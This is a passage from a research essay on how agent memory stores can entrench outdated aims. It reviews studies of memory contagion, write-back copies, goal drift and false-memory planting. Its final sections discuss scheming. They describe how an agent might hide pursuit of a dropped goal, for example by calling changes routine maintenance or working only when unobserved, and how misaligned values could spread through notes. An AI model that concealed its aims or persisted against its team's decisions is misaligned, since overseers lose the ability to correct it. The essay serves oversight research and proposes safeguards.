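where e is the agent's error rate, and 0.76 and 0.90 are the shares of wrong and right queries that it approved. They calculate 28% without feedback and 45% with it, and observed 42%. But the 28% assumes an error rate of 32%, which the agent achieved only when it retrieved no approved mistakes. The agent with no memory got 47.6% of questions wrong. At that rate the formula gives 43% with no feedback at all, so the grader's leniency is enough to explain the observed figure.

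A stronger grader may not solve the problem if it overrates the same mistakes. In the store of factual answers, the correlation between grades and correctness was 0.22. Corrections by GPT-5.4 raised it only to 0.32, while a checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81.

### Preferences passed on through the store

Stored answers can also reflect a grader's bias. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had one agent write four answers to each question, and a grader that favoured long answers chose which to store. A second agent, which had no such grader, then retrieved five stored answers for each new question. Liu measured how much the scores of the second agent's answers differed from those of an agent that used an unbiased store.

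The difference was 13.2 with DeepSeek-Chat, with a confidence interval of 9.1 to 21.1. When a language model summarised the memories first, the difference fell to 2.0. It was 0.00 with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was also 0.00 in all 15 controlled runs with a preference for answers that cite authorities. Liu couldn't reproduce an early positive result for that preference.

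Newer models may be less inclined to copy the length of an example, but this was a mild test because the biased grader's choices averaged 298 words and an unbiased grader's averaged 290. A difference of exactly 0.00 is also odd for free text, and might mean that the scoring method couldn't distinguish between the answers.

Liu then varied the share of biased memories in the store. The table gives the results for length.

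| Biased share of the store | Biased share of retrieved memories | Difference in the second agent's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 50% | 3.8 |
| 60% | 77% | 6.1 |
| 80% | 80% | 7.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 9.7 |

The effect is roughly proportional to the biased share. Liu concludes that no safe threshold is apparent, but the smallest share tested was 20%, and the figure of 1.2 has no confidence interval.

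The paper also reports that agents retrieved biased memories in 78% of cases for length and 82% for authority. These rates are hard to interpret without the biased share of the store, which Liu doesn't give for them. If 80% of the store was biased, a search that ignored bias would return about 80% biased memories, but if only 20% was, a rate of 78% would be nearly four times what chance predicts. The rates also depend on how cases were counted. If a case counts whenever at least one of the five retrieved memories is biased, random retrieval would reach 78% with only 26% of the store biased.

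The table is more informative because it gives both shares. The largest excess is 17 points, at a biased share of 60%. If Liu used six test questions here, as in the comparison of models, that is five of 30 places. The search therefore returned biased memories roughly in proportion to their number, so adding more of them to the store will increase their influence.

### Copies instead of counts

Write-back, which means storing an answer that a retrieved memory helped to shape, can add such records. It is a concrete case of the loop between decisions and records that Du describes. If an agent picks one of several equally relevant records at random and writes another like it, the number of records on a subject acts as a use count. This is Pólya's urn with g = 1 and no counter.

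If a share a of new records restate something the agent retrieved and the rest introduce new subjects, a subject that first appeared in record i has on average

(N/i)^a

records by the time the store holds N. With a = 0.75, a subject from record 10 has about 178 records in a store of 10,000, while one from record 1,000 has about six. In practice a few copies may be enough to fill a search's results.

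In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested write-back directly. For each of 190 questions, they stored an outdated claim, which was really the answer to a different question. They then left it alone, searched for it six times, or searched for it six times and stored a new version after each search. After that, they added a verified correction and asked the question. The table gives the range over four memory systems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the answers. The first row shows search results weighted by their rank and their similarity to the original claim.

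| | No write-back (with or without repeated searches) | Write-back after each search |
|---|---|---|
| Old claim's share of search results before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| Searches that returned the correction | 100% | 69–80% |
| Answers that repeated the old claim | 0% | 20–23% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 64–68% |

Searching alone had no effect, so these systems evidently didn't reinforce the claim when they retrieved it. Writing six copies had a large, lasting effect. The old claim's share stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 over 30 further searches with no more writing.

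This is strong evidence of what copies do once they exist, but it doesn't show how often an agent would write them on its own, because the benchmark itself wrote a copy after every search. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) provides some evidence that agents do write copies on their own. Its agents had to remember five constraints, such as a traveller's vegetarian diet, and they saved the same facts repeatedly until the duplicates pushed other constraints out of the eight memories each search returned. With a duplicate check, which blocked 109 saves over 20 runs, the agents met all five constraints in 18 of the runs. The check missed some paraphrases, such as "Traveler is vegetarian" and "User is vegetarian".

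Xiong and colleagues compared a driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. When the agent stored everything, the performance gap widened as the tasks went on, as one would expect if copied mistakes led to more mistakes. The gap closed when the agent stored only good examples.

Results differed in an experiment with teams of agents. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that shared a memory store for six rounds, with and without letting them read it. With Claude Opus 5, the agents proposed 8.3 memories per scenario when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't, so about three-quarters of their proposals depended on reading earlier memories. But the number of false memories stored over 60 scenarios barely changed,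 at 28 with reading and 27 without. Agents using the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B proposed slightly fewer memories when they could read the store, so some models may hardly restate what they read.

So write-back can be common without multiplying false claims. But six rounds is a short time, and the count of false memories doesn't show whether true but outdated ones multiplied.

Copies also affect the answer after the search has returned the right record. Li, Wang and colleagues had a separate model answer questions from the shared store alone. When the store held one false memory on the subject and no true one, the model repeated the falsehood 97% to 99% of the time. When the store held one of each, the model gave the false answer without the true one 15% of the time, but this rose to 42% when there were three or more false memories and one true one. Attackers can exploit this by planting false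 memories.

Li, Yao and colleagues limit copies by tracing each record to its source and letting only one record per source into the prompt. Their full method also removes records that a verified correction has replaced, and checks the answer against that correction. It raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. Most of the benefit depended on having the correction, because accuracy was only 63.7% when the software filtered the records without supplying the verified answer. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full method reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The benchmark also supplied labels linking each copy to its source, and an ordinary store might lack those labels.

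### Rewriting old memories

Some agents rewrite their notes instead of adding new ones. This prevents copies from piling up, but an early note can still shape later versions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model turned the correct solutions into general lessons. When it wrote the lessons in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, but when it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% after ten rounds.

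To find the cause, the researchers restricted what the model could see and do during an update.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy on a stream of puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original examples and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

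Forbidding rewriting, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging step, raised accuracy by only 6.8 points. Hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20. This is the most direct evidence that the memories a model has already written affect the ones it writes next, but it measures the harm to accuracy, not whether the early lessons survived.

Rewriting can also distort an early note. In the study, lessons tended to lose the conditions under which they applied. "Leave vendor X if it raises its prices again" could become "leave vendor X" after a few updates. More capable models had the same trouble when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without memory. With memory, it reached 80% but was down to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still better than its 40% without memory.

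New experience triggered the updates in those tests, but retrieval triggers them in REALM, a system that Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*. After each question, a language model adds, strengthens or weakens links between the memories it has just used, without changing the memories' text. Later searches can follow those links.

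This applies retrieval reinforcement to links, but links can also be weakened. Strengthening a link with confidence c moves its weight a fraction c of the way to 1, and weakening moves it the same fraction of the way to a fixed minimum. At c = 0.5, three rounds of strengthening raise a weight from 0.40 to 0.93. One round of weakening then lowers it to about 0.46 if the minimum is near zero, so a link that gained its weight early can lose it quickly.

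These updates raised accuracy by 2.0 points on LoCoMo and 2.1 on LongMemEval, another benchmark of long conversations. When Song and colleagues shuffled the LoCoMo questions, accuracy stayed about the same, which counts against the idea that the earliest retrievals fix how well the system works. Shuffling is a limited test of lock-in, though, because different memories could come to dominate in each order without changing the overall score. The links also had little chance to affect accuracy on LoCoMo, where the initial search found about 85% of the evidence before following any links.

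## What this means for an aim recorded early

The vendor X note would have to meet five conditions to become entrenched:

1. The agent records it as a standing aim.
2. It matches many later requests.
3. The store's rule favours it over newer notes.
4. The model acts on it.
5. Nobody corrects it, or the correction has no effect.

If each condition held half the time, independently of the others, about 3% of early aims would meet all five. But the conditions probably aren't independent. A broadly worded note matches more requests, so the model has more chances to act on it, and each action can leave notes and code that support the aim.

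### From a remark to a standing aim

An agent can turn a passing remark into an aim by writing it down. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored after working through past conversations. Of the stored proposals that the user had never accepted, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. When a stored proposal applied only in certain circumstances, OpenJarvis kept that restriction in 4% to 11% of cases.

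So if the agent suggested leaving vendor X and the team lead never replied, the store might hold a decision that nobody made. "Leave vendor X for backups" might be stored as "Leave vendor X". These percentages cover only proposals that reached the store, so they don't show how often a stray suggestion gets stored. A read-only store would preserve the same errors, because they occur before any retrieval.

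### One aim under three rules

Suppose the agent records "move the project off vendor X" on the first day. The team works on storage for four weeks, and searches return the note 100 times. The team then spends four weeks on the sign-in page, and no search returns the note. Two weeks into that work, the agent records that the company has renewed its contract with vendor X. At the end of the eight weeks, a developer asks for video uploads, and both notes match the request equally well.

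The table compares them with two useful notes. The agent has retrieved one, the build command, every working day. It has retrieved the other, a warning to back up customer files before changing storage settings, only twice, most recently six weeks ago. One of those two risky tasks failed, while nine in ten of the project's other tasks succeed.

| Note | Recency score | Use count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
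| Move off vendor X | 0.03 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Contract renewed | 0.19 | 0 | 0.50 (starting value) |
| Build command | 0.89 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Back up customer files | 0.01 | 2 | 0.50 |

Under a recency refresh, the aim's recency score has decayed, and its 100 retrievals no longer matter. The contract note scores 0.16 higher. If the search returns both notes, both go back to full recency, and their ranking depends on relevance from then on. The aim would keep an advantage only if storage requests kept retrieving it without the contract note.

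If a system counts how often each memory is used, the result depends on how much weight the count has. If a memory's chance of retrieval is proportional to its count plus one, the agent picks the aim over the contract note 99% of the time. MemX gives the count little weight and also scores recency, so it would score the contract note about 0.03 higher. In Codex, even if the aim's 100 retrievals had all been citations, the aim would be two days from dropping out of the selection.

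Scoring memories by success rate keeps the aim's advantage for longer, because a quiet month doesn't lower the rate. With the weights in Simsek's experiment, the contract note would need a similarity score 0.27 higher than the aim's to outrank it. The aim scores as high on success as the build command, although the agent could have finished the storage tasks without the aim. Even a harmful aim that lowered the success rate from 90% to 80% would settle at a score of 0.80, well above a new note's 0.50. A test of the upload feature shows whether files upload, but not whether the team wanted a different supplier.

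CoEvo-Mem's starting values would narrow this gap by giving the contract note a higher initial value, and BEAM's reruns would narrow it by removing the credit the aim gets for tasks that succeed without it.

The backup warning scores badly under all three rules because the agent rarely needs it, and mostly needs it in tasks that often fail. A store that deletes low-scoring notes could lose it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar loss when agents compact their context by summarising or dropping earlier text to save space. Agents stopped obeying standing instructions that compaction had removed. The effect was 8.3 times as large for an organisation's own policies as for hard safety norms. Restoring the instructions word for word, which took about 47 tokens, reduced violations to zero, although Chen also reports cases where this fails.

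A designer could protect the backup warning in the same way, by loading it in every session. But loading a mistaken aim in every session would entrench it just as firmly. Legitimate instructions also benefit from reinforcement. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, explains that agents often choose steps that make sense locally but depart from the overall objective, and that storing an explicit goal counteracts this. If the team is leaving vendor X, the note's 100 retrievals helped the agent do its job, but none of the three scores measures whether anyone still wants the move.

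### Acting on an aim after the team has dropped it

Even if the search returns both notes, the model still has to recognise that the renewed contract overrides the aim. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation, in which a user's preference changes during a long conversation and a later request depends on the new preference. The table shows how often two models followed the outdated one. A-Mem and LightMem are memory systems for language-model agents.

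| How the model received its memories | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 56% | 16% |
| Plain similarity search | 59% | 22% |
| MemoryBank | 51% | 23% |
| A-Mem | 65% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 59% | 41% |
| LightMem | 70% | 49% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model, did poorly with every system. With A-Mem, it received both versions of the preference in 99% of cases but answered only 24% of those correctly. An agent can therefore follow an old aim even when it also retrieves the replacement. DeepSeek V4 Flash did much better with most systems, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

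With DeepSeek V4 Flash, MemoryBank did about as well as plain search. This result is weak evidence for or against its reinforcement rule, because the benchmark doesn't simulate months of use.

When Xiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash "Are you sure?", its accuracy on these questions fell with every system they tried. A developer who only questions the agent's choice of supplier might therefore get the same choice again. Stating the current decision outright seems more likely to work, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test that.

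The contract note is harder to handle than a plain reversal because it never mentions the plan to leave. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. In one of their examples, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, and the assistant should realise that the cycling plans no longer apply. They wrote 400 such scenarios. For each, they asked models whether the old information still held, asked a question that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, though newer models may do better.

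A right answer doesn't prove that the agent has dropped the old aim. As *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) points out, an agent can answer correctly from nearby text while the obsolete memory remains active in the store. The agent might decide against replacing vendor X today because the developer has just mentioned the contract, then resume the work next week in a session where nobody mentions it.

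### The case for concern

Broad aims are the most likely to persist. "Reduce our dependence on outside suppliers" has no end point, unlike "Move the project off vendor X", which ends when the move is complete. The broader aim could also match almost any request that involves a code library, a payment service or a hosting plan.

Models also apply memories where they don't belong. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks to which their stored preferences, such as being careful with money, didn't apply. The preferences worsened the models' choice of tool settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios to stress-test the models, so these rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. But all eight models showed the problem, and filtering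 memories for relevance didn't fully solve it. A complaint about one of vendor X's invoices could have a similar effect if the agent stored it as a general preference for cheap suppliers.

Promotion makes small effects add up. If a developer starts 20 sessions a week, a promoted aim enters about 1,000 prompts a year. If it changes the agent's choices in 1% of them, that makes about ten changes a year, and each may add code or notes that make the next change look like established practice. If the tasks succeed anyway, outcome feedback gives nobody a reason to examine the aim.

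### The case against concern

A narrow aim in a searchable store is much more likely to fade. Most agents don't reinforce memories. In those that do, a limited bonus can't overcome a large difference in relevance, and a recency bonus disappears over a few weeks of other work. The team can also correct the agent directly, for example by saying "We're staying with vendor X", which leaves the model far less to infer than a note about a contract would.

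Agents often ignore their own records, too. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes a coding agent that saved a lesson after each failure, reread its lessons at the start of every conversation, and still let the same bug happen five times. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the agents in AI Village, a long-running public experiment with agents that have their own computers, keep exhaustive records but don't reread them. An agent that neglects an old aim may therefore neglect the backup warning as well.

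An old note also competes with the user's current request. If the developer asks for video uploads on vendor X's service, the agent would have to go against the request to follow the aim. Studies of goal drift examine how well agents keep to their current instructions.

### Tests of goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed the models towards the other goal. The researchers scored drift by how much less of the budget the models invested in line with the assigned goal than in a run without pressure, with 0 meaning no drift and 1 the maximum. When the prompt just stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced drift substantially.

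In another of their tests, which is closer to the vendor X case, the models had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. All of them drifted more after a longer temporary phase, either by continuing to buy shares that suited the temporary goal or by failing to sell the ones they held. The researchers found signs that the models increasingly copied patterns in their context as it grew longer.

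Newer models resist pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model tested except the old GPT-4o-mini. However, several newer models drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. After a long temporary phase, some invested new money according to the current goal but didn't sell the old shares. By analogy, an agent told to stay with vendor X might build new features on its service but leave half-finished replacements in place.

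In the closest test of an early aim, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new one, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. The models received no message about the change, so it was easy to miss.

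An aim's content matters too. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three models readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted abandoning those values. Violations tended to increase as context accumulated. An agent might therefore be less likely to abandon the vendor X aim if its note gave a security flaw, rather than a high price, as the reason for leaving.

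More recent agents do well on long tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents spent hours building browser games, making around a thousand model calls and compacting their context several times. gpt-6.1-sol scored 100% and kimi-k3 scored 96.1% on whether their work still served the task, including any changes approved along the way. On large tasks, gpt-6.1-sol's adherence to the plan it had written at the start fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run. Most of the departures were for work approved after it had written the plan. This is good evidence that a current agent can put clearly stated new instructions ahead of its own early record.

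None of these tests used a memory store that agents searched across sessions. The models received the earlier goals in their instructions or in the history in their context. The tests therefore provide evidence about whether a model acts on an old aim that it can see, but not about whether a retrieval rule keeps returning that aim.

### Deployed agents and their old goals

Accounts of deployed agents returning to old recorded goals are rare and anecdotal. The clearest is Martin's *i built the monster*, which describes changing an agent's role from running a group of agents to being one of the team. Martin rewrote the file that defined the agent's identity, but it kept returning to its old role, which also appeared in its session logs, stored memories and drafts. Another agent then edited 129 files to remove the old role. Martin wrote the account that same night, so it doesn't show whether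 the change lasted.

Memory was evidently involved, but the number of places that mentioned the old role seems to have mattered more than any use count. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that agents are harder to govern when changes to them are hard to reverse. A developer can delete one note in seconds, but removing copies spread over 129 files is harder.

*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), a developer's account of several agents, describes a status file that had become a log of one agent's corrections. The agent loaded it first in every session, which apparently helped to recreate the state that the log described. When the developer emptied a similar file for a different agent, the journal reappeared in another file that the agent also loaded at startup, where it reached 66 kilobytes and covered 144 sessions. The text persisted through files that the agents always loaded,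 without any search.

AI Village provides a longer record because its organisers regularly replace the agents' goal. In December 2025, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), an organiser asked the agents to choose new goals instead of continuing the previous one, and to note this in their memories. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) and *Improve your memory!* (2026) describe similar messages telling the agents that they could record the old goal as finished. The summaries of those weeks mention no agent that returned to an old goal against instructions. One agent tried to email volunteers about a park clean-up after that goal had ended, but the organiser had invited the agents to wrap it up.

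This suggests that agents can drop an aim when somebody tells them to and they write it down. It doesn't show what would happen without the reminder. Language models wrote the summaries, which carry a warning that they may be inaccurate. A mistaken belief lasted longer in the Village. For weeks, the agents believed that only administrators could publish a certain kind of web page, until one agent found an organiser's comment saying otherwise.

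Agents can also lose an early aim that they should have kept. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user complains that Codex replaced the original criterion for success with findings from its own reviews, and that recent activity dominated its compacted context. If that is common, many early aims will disappear before a retrieval rule can favour them.

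### From a persistent note to scheming

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' goals in order to pursue its own. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines scheming more narrowly, as performing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Such a model has to understand that it is in training, know what training rewards, and care about what happens after the current episode. It also has to believe that scoring well now will help it, or other AIs, gain the power to shape what happens later.

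An episode, in this sense, is the period over which training directly pushes the model to care about results. It doesn't necessarily match a chat or a task, even if the developers call those episodes. So the vendor X note doesn't give the model a beyond-episode goal just by lasting 30 sessions. The aim could persist entirely through the file, with the model reading the note each morning and following it as an instruction for that day's work, without caring what happens tomorrow.

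Carlsmith thinks models might develop beyond-episode goals because goals don't come with time limits by default. But training penalises such a goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward in the current episode for a later benefit. That penalty acts on the model's weights, so it doesn't affect a note written after training. Only the store's rules and people's corrections can remove the note. Carlsmith also mentions that an early goal could lock in during training even if the training process would otherwise favour a different kind of model. This is only an analogy for lock-in in a memory store, because it happens in the weights rather than in a file.

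The vendor X note would become part of a scheme only if the agent treated leaving the supplier as its own goal, knew that the team no longer wanted to leave, and hid its work because it expected people to stop it. It might describe a replaced component as routine maintenance, or work on the move only when it thought nobody would check. A high use count does not cause any of this behavior. An agent that openly reports "this change also moves us off vendor X" is following an outdated instruction.

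Memory could still make scheming more likely. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that what an agent learns and keeps across sessions can alter its alignment. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a specific way this could happen. A model that dislikes some policy of its developer, but acts on this only occasionally, might on one of those occasions write a prominent note to influence later sessions. Values that involve seeking long-term influence would spread most readily this way, because they give the model a reason to pass them on. A model that rarely schemes could then start to scheme consistently.

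That argument relies on deliberate writing, and retrieval reinforcement would only add to its effect, for example by bringing the note into more sessions once a few had used it. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example. Its suggested safeguards include resetting the memory from time to time, monitoring the agent with a copy of the model that can't access the memory, and tracking how often agents refer to each item. A use count could therefore serve as a warning sign, although it would probably flag routine items such as the build command first.

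*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how an early aim could also gain influence through reflection. An agent that reasons about conflicting goals may come to see them as cases of a simpler, broader one and save that conclusion. For example, "leave vendor X" and "avoid long contracts" might become "keep the project independent of outsiders", which would match more requests than either original. The post suggests, without measurements, that reflection could turn goals that arise only in certain contexts into beyond-episode goals, which shared memory could then spread. It also says such changes are easier to catch when the agent stores its memories as readable text, as most current agents do.

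A developer who suspected that more than an outdated note was behind the agent's behavior could delete the aim and its copies, tell the agent that the team is staying, and watch what it does. If the note had persisted by accident, the agent should stop working on leaving, apart from some confusion over half-replaced components. If the agent wrote the aim back in different words and left it out of its reports, that would be evidence of concealment, which retrieval reinforcement can't explain.
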